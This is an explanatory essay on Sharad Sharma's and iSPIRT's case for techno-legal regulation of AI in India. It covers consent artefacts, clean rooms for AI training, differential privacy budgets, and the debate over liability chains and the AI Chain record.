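# Sharad Sharma's case for techno-legal regulation of AI

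## What does Sharad Sharma argue, and how did the idea grow out of India's data protection debate?

Sharad Sharma is an Indian technology entrepreneur and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a volunteer think tank that designs and promotes public digital systems. He argues for what he calls techno-legal regulation, in which technical systems enforce or record compliance with a rule, and the law sets the duty and the penalty. He now applies the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), but it grew out of a decade of Indian work on the narrower problem of how people can let a bank or a hospital pass on their personal data and still keep some control over it.

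### Sharma, iSPIRT and India Stack

Sharma studied at the Delhi College of Engineering and held research and development posts at AT&T, Lucent, Veritas, Symantec and Yahoo, according to The/Nudge's profile *Sharad Sharma*. He has sat on the government's National Startup Advisory Council and on the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. He co-founded iSPIRT in 2013, according to *Public Technology and Public Policy* (2022), a podcast with him as guest. iSPIRT has no official powers. Its influence comes from drawing up designs that ministries and regulators then adopt. The Morning Context's *The architect behind Indian tech exceptionalism* called Sharma "among the most powerful people in the Indian tech landscape".

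Sharma has published little at length on regulating AI. His statements on it come mostly from a television interview and a conference speech, and his longer co-written papers deal mainly with data. iSPIRT volunteers wrote most of the detailed case. Antara Vats, Vibhav Mithal and Sunu Engineer, for instance, wrote iSPIRT's *Open House on DEPA Training #3*. The volunteers' claims sometimes go further than anything Sharma has put his name to, and in one place they seem to conflict with his views.

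Both build on India's experience with digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which public agencies and private firms run their own services. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023), writing for Carnegie India, describe DPI as a framework of technology, markets and governance. SFLC.in's *DPI*, an essay otherwise sceptical of the Indian programme, notes that the G20 definition also includes "applicable legal frameworks".

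India Stack is India's set of such systems. Sharma usually explains it as three flows. Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number with biometric checks, handles the flow of people. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) handles the flow of money between any two banks or payment apps. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing data under machine-readable permission, handles the flow of information. In *Digital Public Infrastructures*, Sharma, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023) counted 1.31 billion Aadhaar numbers, and they counted more than 10.5 billion UPI payments in September 2023. DEPA was much smaller, with 28.4 million linked accounts in October 2023.

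Sharma applies the techno-legal idea beyond data. His slide deck *India Stack* lists techno-legal regulation as one design element of "open networks" and marks it as present in six of seven cases, including small-business credit, health services and drones.

### From a consent layer to a data protection law

iSPIRT produced a first design for DEPA in 2016. That year India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued directions for account aggregators, a new kind of licensed company that carries a customer's consent and financial records from one institution to another. India then had no general data protection law. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled, by nine votes to none, that privacy is a fundamental right. In 2018 a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna produced a draft bill that borrowed heavily from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

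The draft became a bill, which the government withdrew in 2022, and Parliament passed a shorter one in August 2023. The deliberation took more than five years (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The technical work went ahead in the meantime. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a DEPA paper in August 2020. On 31 August 2021, senior policymakers met online to discuss "data empowerment". They included Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission and Agustín Carstens, head of the Bank for International Settlements. In its account of the meeting, iSPIRT used the term "techno-legal" for technical protocols that reflect privacy principles. The account aggregators went live that September.

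So in India the technology came first and the statute followed two years later. Between those dates, the Bank for International Settlements published *The design of a data governance system*, in which Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that rules for particular sectors were "leading the way" in the absence of a national law. They argue that the GDPR's requirement of notice and consent is hard to enforce, so a company can carry on much as before once a user has clicked to agree. In their view, the GDPR promises more than anyone yet has the means to deliver, and they offer DEPA as a way to deliver it.

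The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) brought that machinery into general law. Under the Act, a person may give, review and withdraw consent through a consent manager, an intermediary that registers with a new Data Protection Board. Account aggregators fill the same role for financial data.

As of December 2026, however, most of the Act is not yet in force. The government's notifications of November 2025 set out three stages for bringing it into effect. The provisions that create the Board applied at once, and those on registering consent managers followed in November 2026. The main duties on companies, the rights of individuals and the penalties do not take effect until May 2027.

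This delay matters because Sharma treats the law and the technology as a pair. In *Triple Helix of R&D, Policy and Markets is Essential*, he told a Delhi audience at a SKOCH Summit, apparently in 2025, that the DPDP Act was important but that DEPA, "the tech counterpart of it", was more so. "The magic happens when DEPA and DPDP work together", he said, and he called this combination techno-legal regulation. The two have not yet worked together outside finance, where the legal half has come from the RBI, which licenses the aggregators and can withdraw a licence.

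### A loan application, step by step

A shopkeeper who wants a loan may have no property to pledge but have two years of steady takings in a bank account. Tiwari and his co-authors set out the steps for such a case.

1. The shopkeeper enrols with an account aggregator and tells it which banks hold the relevant accounts.
2. The shopkeeper applies to a lender.
3. The lender chooses a request from a set of standard templates. The template fixes the purpose, the records that this purpose needs and the time for which the lender may keep them. The lender sends the request to the aggregator.
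4. The aggregator shows the request to the shopkeeper, who approves or refuses it. Approval creates a consent artefact, a machine-readable record of what data the person agrees to share, with whom, for what purpose and for how long.
5. The aggregator passes the request on to the bank.
6. The bank verifies it and sends the records, in encrypted form, through the aggregator to the lender.

The aggregator knows who is sending and receiving the records but cannot read them. No records can be sent without a valid artefact. The iSPIRT volunteers are referring to this step when they contrast rules that a system enforces with rules that the law merely suggests.

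The design follows the ORGANS principles, under which consent should be open (in its technical standards), revocable, granular, auditable, preceded by notice, and secure. Some of these become conditions of the data transfer itself, while others depend on what people do afterward.

| Principle | What the system does | What it leaves to law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Makes the lender state a purpose before it can ask for data | Whether the lender keeps to that purpose |
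| Amount of data | Limits the request to the records in the template | Whether the template itself asks for too much |
| Duration | Writes a retention period into the artefact | Whether the lender deletes its copy on time |
| Revocation | Lets the borrower withdraw consent, which stops further transfers | What happens to records already in the lender's hands |
| Audit | Keeps a machine-readable record of every consent | Finding out what the lender did inside its own systems |

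The right-hand column shows the serious problem. Tiwari and his co-authors, Sharma among them, acknowledge that once the lender has the data, "there is no feature in this architecture" that can assure the borrower of proper use. Digital records are easy to copy. A lender could train a marketing model on the shopkeeper's statements, or sell them, without leaving a trace in the consent system, and the shopkeeper would have to rely on a regulator or a court. The paper proposes a confidential clean room, a hardware-protected environment in which the lender could run its analysis and take away the result but not the records. In 2022 this was a plan. iSPIRT has since made the clean room the centre of its scheme for AI training, which it recently set out in *Reimagining Data Empowerment for the Age of Intelligence*.

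It is also unclear how free the consent is. The paper blames sweeping consent on impatient users who want the service and do not know what their data are worth. A granular request is easier to understand, but a shopkeeper who needs the loan will probably approve whatever the lender asks for. The artefact also governs only uses of data that rest on consent. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that the DPDP Act has gaps in enforcement and deterrence, and that it is less centred on consent than people suppose because it contains many exemptions and other legal grounds for processing. When a company or ministry relies on one of those other grounds, a consent manager has no consent to check.

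### The argument

The shortest statement of Sharma's argument about AI is the abstract for *Digital Public Goods and the AI Economy*, a talk at Harvard's Mittal South Asia Institute. According to the abstract, India's markets in aggregate data (large pooled datasets like those used to train AI) are "frozen due to our inability to enforce contract law expeditiously". A hospital group, for example, will not hand its records to a start-up under a contract if a breach would take years to litigate. The proposed solution is a public technical system that protects the data during the collaboration, so that the hospital depends less on a court afterwards. The abstract is undated, but it mentions the 2023 Act and a student in the class of 2025 who had studied India Stack "over the summer", so the talk most likely took place in the autumn of 2023 or 2024. It is also unsigned, and the wording may be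 the organisers' own.

In 2022 Sharma had made a more general version of the point in an opinion article for ThePrint, written with Chintan Vaishnav, head of the Indian government's Atal Innovation Mission, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. They complained that European measures against the large technology companies rely on fines and so come "ex post facto". In India, they wrote, "architecture is the act", because the country builds the infrastructure itself and can make it interoperable and private by default. They still saw a role for law, comparing technology to a hammer that drives broad principles into code and legal language to a scalpel for nuance and unusual cases.

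The volunteers added premises about capacity and about AI itself. In iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, which dates from September 2025, Sunu Engineer, Subodh Sharma, Raj Shekhar and Harshit Kacholiya replied to the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who had doubted that the approach could settle liability for AI harms. Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

- **P1** (Sharma, Vaishnav and Verdier): Penalties come after the harm, and larger penalties do not undo it.
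- **P2** (the Harvard abstract): Indian courts enforce contracts too slowly for organisations to trust one another with valuable data.
- **P3** (the volunteers): India has too few judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people.
- **P4** (the volunteers): Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which AI will fail, so the rules must change quickly as failures come to light.
- **P5** (Sharma and his co-authors, on data sharing): A technical system can apply a rule to every transaction, at the moment it happens and at low cost.
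- **Conclusion:** Regulators should build the rules into technical systems and keep the law as support.

The first four premises concern the weakness of ordinary law. On their own, they would equally support hiring more judges or licensing fewer companies. P5 turns them into an argument for technology, and its evidence comes from consent for data sharing, which is simpler than AI.

### How well the premises hold

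P1, the claim that law acts too late, is true of fines but less true of law in general. The GDPR imposes duties before anyone processes any data, and only the penalty comes late. Sharma and his co-authors are really objecting to duties that companies can ignore until someone catches them. The paper with Tiwari makes this more careful complaint. A techno-legal system has the same weakness wherever its controls stop applying, as the lender's copy of the bank records shows.

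There is good evidence for the first half of P2. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* put the time needed to enforce a commercial contract in India at 1,445 days, against 164 in Singapore. It is less clear that slow courts explain the frozen data markets. According to the abstract, only the United States and China have working markets in aggregate datasets. Singapore has fast courts but is not on that list, so fast enforcement cannot be sufficient. In an earlier post in the same iSPIRT series, the volunteers Hari Subramanian and Gaurav Aggarwal give a different reason, which is that governments and companies, often traditional firms with little interest in AI, keep their data to themselves. Sharma and colleagues also mention weak incentives for individuals and the risk that someone could re-identify the people in a dataset. A clean room might help with re-identification, but it would not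 give a reluctant ministry a reason to share its data.

P3 is the most obviously compelling premise. India's law minister told Parliament in July 2023 that more than 50 million cases were pending. The *India Justice Report 2025* counted about 15 judges for every million people, far fewer than the 50 the Law Commission recommended in 1987. The backlog has persisted even though the judiciary's digital programme, the e-Courts project, dates back to 2007 (Mehta and Nayak, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*).

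Still, the backlog is an imperfect measure. The 50 million cases include every criminal trial and land dispute in the country, while complaints under the DPDP Act will go to the Data Protection Board, and the Act bars civil courts from hearing matters the Board handles. The Board's own capacity is a better test, and on that the volunteers seem right, since the government has fixed its membership at four. The harder problem for them is that technical enforcement needs supervisors too. The account aggregator system has the RBI as regulator, an industry body called Sahamati to certify participants and settle disputes between them, and an RBI subsidiary to maintain the technical standards. That may well be cheaper than thousands of judges, though neither Sharad Sharma nor the volunteers have published a comparison. Some disputes will also reach a judge whatever the system records. In *DEPA AI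 Chain*, Subodh Sharma, a volunteer not to be confused with Sharad, concedes that iSPIRT's proposed log of AI activity would supply evidence and "not automatic verdicts".

P4 is the most interesting premise, but the weakest as an argument for technology. The volunteers reason that where regulators can list the possible failures, law can do 80 percent of the work and technology 20. Where regulators cannot, as with AI, the split should be "80 percent tech 20 percent human", because engineers can revise a system faster than a legislature can revise a statute. The volunteers do not derive these numbers, which are best read as a figure of speech. The argument is weak because code must be specified in more detail in advance than law. In the same post, the volunteers say that a policy can become executable code so long as its rules are "unambiguous and computable", with every exception written down.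 Nobody can write such rules for a failure they have not thought of. A judge can apply a standard such as reasonable care to a case that no one foresaw, but a program that checks for known violations will let that case through.

The volunteers also seem to differ from Sharma here. In his article with Vaishnav and Verdier, code implements the broad principles and law handles the unusual cases. In the volunteers' post, unusual and unforeseen cases are the reason for having more code. The two positions are compatible if people discover the failures and engineers then add each new check, which is roughly what the volunteers mean by an "evolutionary" approach. But the speed of that process depends on how quickly someone notices the harm and who has the authority to change the rule. The approach is promoted as acting before harm occurs, so the volunteers make a considerable concession when they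 say that current technology may be unable to enforce use limitation or data minimisation in AI beforehand, and that the realistic aim may be to detect violations afterwards.

P5 has a track record, at least in finance. In the first 30 weeks, the aggregators handled 230,000 consent requests, about 1,000 a day. Banks answered 90 to 95 percent of them successfully, typically within seconds. One pricing plan charged lenders a set-up fee plus five rupees (about seven US cents) for each retrieval. In February 2025 Sharma told France 24, in *If we play AI right, it'll lift many Indians out of poverty*, that the system was running at 120 million consents a year, or about 330,000 a day, and that he expected 600 million by the end of that year. These figures show that machine-readable consent works at scale, but not how often lenders later misused the data, which the system does not track. The participants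 were also mostly banks and other firms that already answered to a financial regulator, which is not true of most AI developers.

Automatic enforcement also produces errors, as India has already seen. Sharma and his co-authors acknowledge the concern that when Aadhaar fails to match a fingerprint, a poor person may lose a welfare payment they are legally entitled to. They respond by pointing to one-time passwords, other identity documents and a grievance procedure as workarounds. All are sensible, but the grievance procedure brings back the human official whom the system was supposed to make unnecessary. The same paper contains the plainest statement of the idea's limits in any work under Sharma's name: any techno-legal framework needs "a clearly defined and enforceable legal framework" behind it. A system built to get around slow courts and scarce officials therefore still depends on them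 and is subject to some of the same delays.

In the France 24 interview, Sharma compared regulation to shaping clay on a potter's wheel, which takes two hands, public policy and public technology. He worried about a generation of Indian children exposed to AI pornography and gambling, and he hoped to train models on health, education and spending records without exposing anyone's privacy. But he dismissed the idea that any regime could stop models from spreading, because a trained model is a set of numerical weights that fits on a USB stick. He said the censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek sits in outer layers that a user can strip away. Safety rules in those layers would be just as easy to remove. If he is right, public infrastructure can constrain developers most effectively while they still need access to somebody else's data.

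## How would rules be built into the training and use of AI?

Hospitals hold much of the data that AI developers still need. In iSPIRT's *Open House on DPI for AI #4*, Sharma and three other volunteers, Gaurav Aggarwal, Umakant Soni and Sunu Engineer, wrote that India has far more proprietary health data than the United States. They wanted to open it to small developers as well as large ones.

iSPIRT's scheme for doing so, DEPA for AI training, now has government backing in draft form. On 30 October 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, unveiled the *DEPA for AI Training Handbook* at a meeting in Bengaluru where Sharma also spoke. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), iSPIRT helped to prepare the draft, which covers bulk records without names. Training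 on such records builds a model. Inference, the use of a finished model on one person's data, comes under a separate scheme.

### Four hospitals and a start-up

Suppose four hospitals hold brain scans and a start-up wants to train a model that outlines tumours. iSPIRT's public code repository, *DEPA for Training*, contains a demonstration of this kind with four data providers. The repository's guide *COVID predictive modelling* describes the steps most fully, using an invented case with three health bodies.

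First, the hospitals register as training data providers, the start-up as a training data consumer, and the company running the hardware as a confidential clean room provider. Only identified parties may take part. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that sets and polices rules for its own members, would enforce this rule by controlling the register.

Each hospital then removes names and numbers from its scans, encrypts the scans, uploads them and keeps the key. In the guide, the data provider (here, the hospital) does this itself, so compliance with the rule against passing on identifiers depends on how carefully the hospital removes them.

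The parties then digitally sign an electronic contract, a machine-readable agreement that lists the datasets and their keys and can also set the purpose, the privacy limit and the payment. They register it with a contract service, which assigns it a number that the start-up must supply when it launches the clean room. Signatures and software together enforce the rule that nobody trains without agreed terms. But software can enforce only the terms it can compute. For instance, it can count training runs, but it cannot check whether the start-up will use the model only for diagnosis next year.

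Before releasing a key, a hospital needs evidence of what the clean room is running. In a step called attestation, the processor supplies a signed report with a fingerprint of the software in its protected memory. The hospital's key store releases the key only if this fingerprint matches that of the program the hospital approved. If the start-up alters the program to save a few scans to a side file, the fingerprint changes and the scans stay encrypted.

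This is the best-enforced rule in the chain, because it does not rely on the start-up's honesty. But a match shows only that the approved program is running, and that program may have a flaw. Researchers have also extracted secrets from protected processors through side channels, such as the timing of operations. The guide's clean room runs only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a Microsoft service checks the attestation. This fits poorly with the volunteer Raj Shekhar's argument, in an iSPIRT post on data sovereignty, that India should not depend on any single provider's infrastructure.

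Inside the clean room, the program decrypts the scans, combines them and trains the model. The training code limits how far any one record can shift the model, and it adds random noise. This enforces the rule that the model should reveal little about any one patient.

Finally, the program encrypts the trained model with a key that the start-up can use. The model and its logs leave the clean room without the scans. The start-up can then copy or sell the model, and the hospitals must rely on contract law, as the shopkeeper did once the lender had the bank records. The hospitals could keep more control by requiring that the finished model stay in a clean room and that users query it there.

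### What differential privacy promises

The noise in the training step serves differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. A training procedure M meets the standard if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every D, D′ and S, where:

- D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. One includes a given patient, say, and the other leaves her out.
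- M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Because M adds noise, the same data can produce different models.
- S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that recognise one particular scan with suspicious confidence.
- Pr is the probability of a result in that set, given the noise.
- e is the constant 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, apart from δ. At ε = 1 one can be at most about 2.7 times the other.
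- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which lets the main limit fail occasionally.

Each training run uses up part of a privacy budget. If the ε values are simply added, a total budget of ε = 3 allows three runs at ε = 1, and the system should refuse a fourth. The δ values add up as well. More precise accounting often gives a lower total, which allows more runs.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain patient's scan is in the data. Leaving δ aside, one run at ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7 percent, and three runs can raise it to about 17 percent. The budget works only if someone counts every run on the same patients, including runs by other start-ups in other clean rooms.

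The choice of δ matters just as much. *COVID predictive modelling* uses ε = 1, δ = 0.01 and a sample of 60,000. A program that published each person's full record with a probability of one in a hundred would meet that standard while exposing about 600 people. The demonstration uses sample data, so it puts nobody at risk, but a hospital that copied these settings into a real contract would get very little protection. Hospitals also need to check what the code treats as one person. If it counts each scan separately, a patient with ten scans could face ten times the stated ε.

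Even with good settings, differential privacy does not ensure that a model is accurate or fair. Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada, the volunteers who explain the method for iSPIRT, acknowledge that noise can reduce accuracy. It may also make the model less fair, because noise that hides one patient's contribution can obscure the data from a group with only a few patients.

Differential privacy also does not restrict how people use the finished model. If the model learns that a certain feature on a scan predicts early death, an insurer could charge more to every patient with that feature, including those whose scans were never in the data.

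### Consent when the system is running

DEPA Inference deals with data about an identifiable person. Suppose a clinic wants to run the finished model on a patient's earlier scans, which another hospital holds. The steps are the same as in the shopkeeper's loan application, except that a consent manager replaces the account aggregator. Engineer and his fellow volunteers write for iSPIRT that without a valid consent artefact, the cryptographic handshake fails and the clinic doesn't get the scans. The design in iSPIRT's *Depa 2.0* covers consent to share data, but not the consent the hospital needed to collect the scans.

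As with the lender's copy of the bank records, this system doesn't control what the recipient does with the data after receiving it. To address this, iSPIRT's DEPA Private Inferencing sends the data to a clean room instead of to the recipient. The recipient's model runs there, retains none of the data and returns a result in a fixed format.

An unsigned iSPIRT post describes the first production use of the clean room, between a commercial bank and a financial technology company. The company wants to know whether a customer already has an account at the bank. The clean room compares the customer's details with the bank's list and returns yes or no, and the bank never sees the details. The system handled more than two million such queries in its first two weeks, 99 percent of them in under a tenth of a second.

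That is good evidence that clean rooms can work quickly and at scale. It is much weaker evidence about AI, since the task is to look up a name on a list. The answer also reveals to the company where its customer banks. A clean room can limit the parties to an agreed output, but someone still has to decide whether they should have agreed to it.

### Bias checks and the supervisor

The volunteers also suggest how the system might check for bias. When a dataset enters the clean room, the system would work out its demographic make-up and compare it with a baseline that a regulator has set. If women supplied 30 percent of the brain scans and the baseline were 50 percent, the system would flag the difference.

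Choosing the baseline is harder than doing the arithmetic. A tumour that is more common in men should produce more scans of men, so the dataset should be compared with patients, not the whole population. A hospital may also have removed details that the check needs, such as age or district. The volunteers say only that "appropriate remedial measures" would follow. Even a dataset with the right proportions can produce a model that makes more mistakes for one group, which only a test of the finished model would reveal.

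The self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would handle much of this. Vats, Mithal and Engineer, writing for iSPIRT, describe it as "not fully fleshed out". They want it to register participants, guide developers and keep regulation light, backed by existing statutes such as the DPDP Act. They also mention testing a model's effects on society before its release, but the methods are still being developed. For Private Inferencing, a non-profit SRO called Samyog already approves the clean-room code and runs the service that releases the keys.

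A self-regulatory organisation that both promotes an industry and polices it has a conflict of interest. The account aggregators' industry body is at least backed by the Reserve Bank of India, whereas Vats and colleagues name no regulator with similar power over AI training. More broadly, Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or specifies the safeguards it must have.

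The parts of the scheme are at very different stages.

| Part | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consent-based sharing through account aggregators | In wide use in finance |
| DEPA Private Inferencing | In production, with a bank and a financial technology company as the first users |
| Clean-room code for AI training | Public, with a warning that it "should not be used in production" |
| *DEPA for AI Training Handbook* | Draft for discussion |
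| Training pilots in finance and healthcare | Planned |
| SRO for AI training | Partly designed, with some functions in the software |
| Demographic check | A suggestion in a blog post |

*India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) describes the Handbook's pilots only as plans. The four hospitals are therefore still hypothetical, and there is no record yet of how often such a system would fail or what it would cost.

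### The debate over the Handbook

The Handbook soon drew criticism. iSPIRT answered in *Reimagining Data Empowerment for the Age of Intelligence*, an unsigned post that restates the objections without naming the critics. The post gives only iSPIRT's side of the debate, and the critics may have made their case better than it does.

One objection concerns consent. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020) based DEPA on the premise that individuals are the best judges of the "right" uses of their data, but in AI training a hospital makes that judgment for thousands of patients at once. iSPIRT replies that the 2020 paper also said consent could not be the only safeguard, and that consent is "permission, not protection". A model may later reproduce people's data word for word even if they agreed to the training.

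The reply's best evidence comes from a Canadian stroke registry that required each patient's consent. Among patients who consented, 6.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of those who did not, presumably because the sickest patients were the least able to sign. A model trained only on the consenting patients would have badly underestimated how deadly strokes are.

This is a strong argument against relying on individual opt-in consent alone, but it does not show that a clean room should replace consent. Patients could have a right to opt out, or an ethics committee could approve each project. A patient may also object to a model's purpose, such as setting insurance prices, even if the model reveals nothing about her, and differential privacy does not address that objection.

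iSPIRT also points out that consent to training is hard to withdraw, because a patient's influence spreads through the whole model. When India's data protection rules came out, industry experts told Kawale and Aryan (2025), in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, that companies could delete the data behind a trained model without affecting its efficiency. For a patient who wants her influence gone, that is precisely the problem. Differential privacy offers a partial answer that iSPIRT could have made more of. With a small ε and δ, the model is already close to one that never used her scan, so she has less to withdraw.

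The legal position is less clear than the volunteers suggest. Subramanian and Galada write that clean rooms remove the need for consent "specifically for data sharing", because no third party receives the raw data. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that the DPDP Act covers AI training only when the data are personal. But according to Business Standard, the Handbook itself warns that simple anonymisation fails because others can re-identify people. If others can re-identify people from the brain scans, the scans are probably still personal data. Once the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, the hospitals would need consent or some other legal ground to process them, even in a clean room. In its reply, iSPIRT accepts that consent must remain wherever the law requires it, but does not say where that is.

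The other main objection is that the design adds little to existing technology. The critics cited Findata in Finland, the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service, and a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine in the United States. The parts are not new. Microsoft (2022) already presented confidential clean rooms as the "next evolution of DEPA" in research slides.

iSPIRT largely concedes this and says that the novelty lies in the combination. UPI did not invent QR codes, after all. The Penn Medicine project, by iSPIRT's account, took 71 institutions years of negotiation over separate legal agreements and computer systems. A standard contract and a shared technical protocol would let the next group of hospitals skip most of that work. This is a reasonable claim, and a better one than any claim to new cryptography. But it is a claim about costs and participation, and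 only a working network of hospitals could test it. A standard contract will not help much if the hospitals' lawyers still want to negotiate every clause.

The critics also said that the Handbook benefits institutions and model builders while overlooking the people whose data is used. iSPIRT points to data collaboratives, intermediaries that would pool data, bargain with developers and share the proceeds. Subramanian and Galada expect most of them to be profit-making companies. The design allows payment to patients but does not require it. A collaborative could pay patients for each scan they supply, but it could hardly pay them according to how much each scan improved the model, because differential privacy works by making each patient's effect on the model nearly undetectable.

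### Should the law prescribe the technology?

It is unclear whether the volunteers think the law should mandate particular technologies. In iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0*, Raj Shekhar argues that this would be a mistake, because the technologies may soon be obsolete. He says the law should require an outcome, such as privacy in AI training, and let developers choose the method. Yet earlier that month, he and three other volunteers had written that without "DEPA Training's cryptographic enforcement", AI systems would train on unauthorised data, because nobody could detect it at scale. Engineer and Subodh Sharma contributed to both posts.

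The two positions could be combined if the law set the outcome and approved DEPA as one way to reach it. A hospital that preferred another method would have to show that its method worked as well. But someone would have to judge each case, and the volunteers' original complaint was that India has too few auditors. The automatic checks take little work because everyone uses compatible software. They could not be used to evaluate a new method, because the key store recognises only approved programs.

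Shekhar offers differential privacy and federated learning as two ways for a developer to preserve privacy, but they deliver different outcomes. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. This keeps the scans in place, but on its own it doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. A law that required only "privacy preservation" would therefore leave unclear which outcome a developer must provide. A regulator that wants a measurable outcome has to choose a measure, and if it chooses ε, it has largely chosen the technology too.

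The sensible compromise is probably to write the measure into regulations that officials can revise quickly, and to leave the choice of software open. Shekhar comes close to proposing this when he asks for defined metrics, regular reviews and audits. But this compromise would bring back some of the human supervision that the techno-legal approach was meant to reduce.

### General-purpose models and agents

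These controls work best when the developer of a specialised model needs data that someone else holds. They can stop the developer from copying the records and limit what the model reveals about the people in them. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* argues that public data is running out and that the next wave of AI will need proprietary data. If so, these controls will apply to more developers.

These rules would mostly not reach general-purpose models, which companies have already trained on vast amounts of public text without requesting data from Indian hospitals. The public DEPA toolkit does not yet support even fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on new data, though the volunteers say that support is coming. Differential privacy would then protect patients whose notes a hospital used for fine-tuning, but it would not affect what the model had already learned, including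 how to write a convincing fraudulent email or find a weakness in a hospital's computer system. A criminal could also download a model's weights and use them without registering with an SRO.

AI agents carry out tasks by using other software. A consent check could stop an agent from opening a patient's records without permission, but an agent with permission could still misread the records and cancel the wrong operation. Running the agent in a clean room would be safer, but Private Inferencing is secure largely because the model keeps no memory and can return only a fixed kind of answer. An agent that books appointments or negotiates with an insurer has to keep a record of what it has done and act on systems outside the room.

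## Can a technical record show who is responsible when AI causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, several companies may have contributed, and each can blame the others. In January 2025 an Indian government subcommittee suggested that technology could help determine who is liable. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the subcommittee worked under an advisory group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. Its *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* came out on 6 January, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology took public comments until 27 February.

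The subcommittee's passage on liability is short and tentative. *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, by Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues, a group of legal academics and a regulatory consultant, reproduces it. The subcommittee saw merit in looking at technical artefacts, "similar to the concept of" the consent artefact, that would "assign immutable and unique identities to participants", so that their activities could be "tracked and recorded to establish liability chains between them". Together with the contracts between participants, such a chain might spread liability among them. Each participant would then have a reason to behave well and to demand the same of its suppliers, which the subcommittee thought could make self-regulation work. According to a summary on the website Creative First, the subcommittee also suggested using unique identifiers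 and watermarks to deal with deepfakes.

The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS), an Indian research organisation, noted in its submission that the report lists end users and "data principals", the people the data describe, among the actors in AI. The permanent identities for participants could therefore be assigned to ordinary people as well as companies.

### Matthan's objection

Rahul Matthan replied on 15 January in a newspaper column, Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation*. He was an unlikely opponent. He wrote that there was probably "no one more in favour of embedding regulation into technology than me", and he liked most of the recommendations. He agreed that India needs no separate AI statute, and he welcomed a coordinating committee and a body of technical advisers. He thought the report borrowed too many principles from rich countries, which can afford to forgo some of AI's benefits.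 But he saved his strongest language for the liability passage. Having a techno-legal hammer, he wrote, does not make every regulatory problem a nail. (Sharad Sharma had used the same hammer more cheerfully in his 2022 article with Vaishnav and Verdier.)

Matthan argued that consent managers cannot establish an immutable and unique identity for anyone. They also cannot see the content they transmit, so they would not know if a bank's file was wrong or what output a lender's model produced from it. To do what the subcommittee wanted, engineers would have to force the consent artefact to do things it was not designed to do. The tracking would also go against the privacy-by-design approach the system is based on. He wrote that it "makes my skin crawl" that the government was even considering it.

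Dadhich and colleagues made much the same technical point and added that forcing an extension of consent artefacts could harm India's existing data privacy and security arrangements.

Matthan is right about consent managers, but the subcommittee wrote of artefacts *similar* to the consent artefact, and he responded as if it had proposed using the consent artefact itself. A new artefact with its own issuer and log would avoid most of his technical complaints. His privacy complaint would still apply, because the subcommittee wanted unchangeable identities and trackable activities.

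### What did "techno-legal" mean?

A day after Matthan's column, the legal academic Sriya Sridhar (2025) pointed out a more basic problem with *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, which did not make clear whether the subcommittee used "techno-legal" to mean regulation by design or only the use of technology to improve regulators' capacity. Regulation by design might require a lender to build a credit model whose decisions it can explain. Improving regulators' capacity would give officials better software for inspecting whatever the lender has chosen to build, without changing the lender's duties. Sridhar also warned that the subcommittee's preference for voluntary commitments could weaken the whole scheme.

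A liability chain could fall on either side of her distinction. If companies can choose whether to keep the log, it is a tool that a regulator can use when it exists. The log becomes part of the design if the law forbids running a credit model without logging it.

In January 2026, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office set out an approach that integrates legal obligations directly into technical systems, according to the Independent Directors Databank's (2026) description of its white paper. The Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said the approach embeds safeguards into AI systems "by design", Public TV reported. These descriptions clarify what the approach is, but a duty to keep a log would still have to come from a statute or a regulator's order.

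The Centre for Internet & Society (CIS) wanted the government to map existing laws and assess the capacity of existing regulators before adopting techno-legal measures. Its example was a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to alter. CIS grants the programme some success but reports, citing research by Kshetri, that it also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The lesson for AI is that a record that is hard to alter helps people whose claims are in it, but may make life harder for anyone whose claim officials left out.

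### How AI Chain would work

iSPIRT's volunteers replied to Matthan in September 2025, and Subodh Sharma described their proposed record, AI Chain, in a separate post. (Sharad Sharma wrote neither.) The design does not ask consent managers to track anybody. Instead, whoever operates an AI system would issue a signed receipt for each event, such as a training run or a single use of a model. As the iSPIRT volunteers describe it, the receipt would hold:

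- an identifier for the user
- the versions of the model and the dataset
- the type of operation
- the time
- the operator responsible.

The receipt would leave out prompts, outputs and personal data. The operator's digital signature shows which key signed the receipt and that nobody has changed it since.

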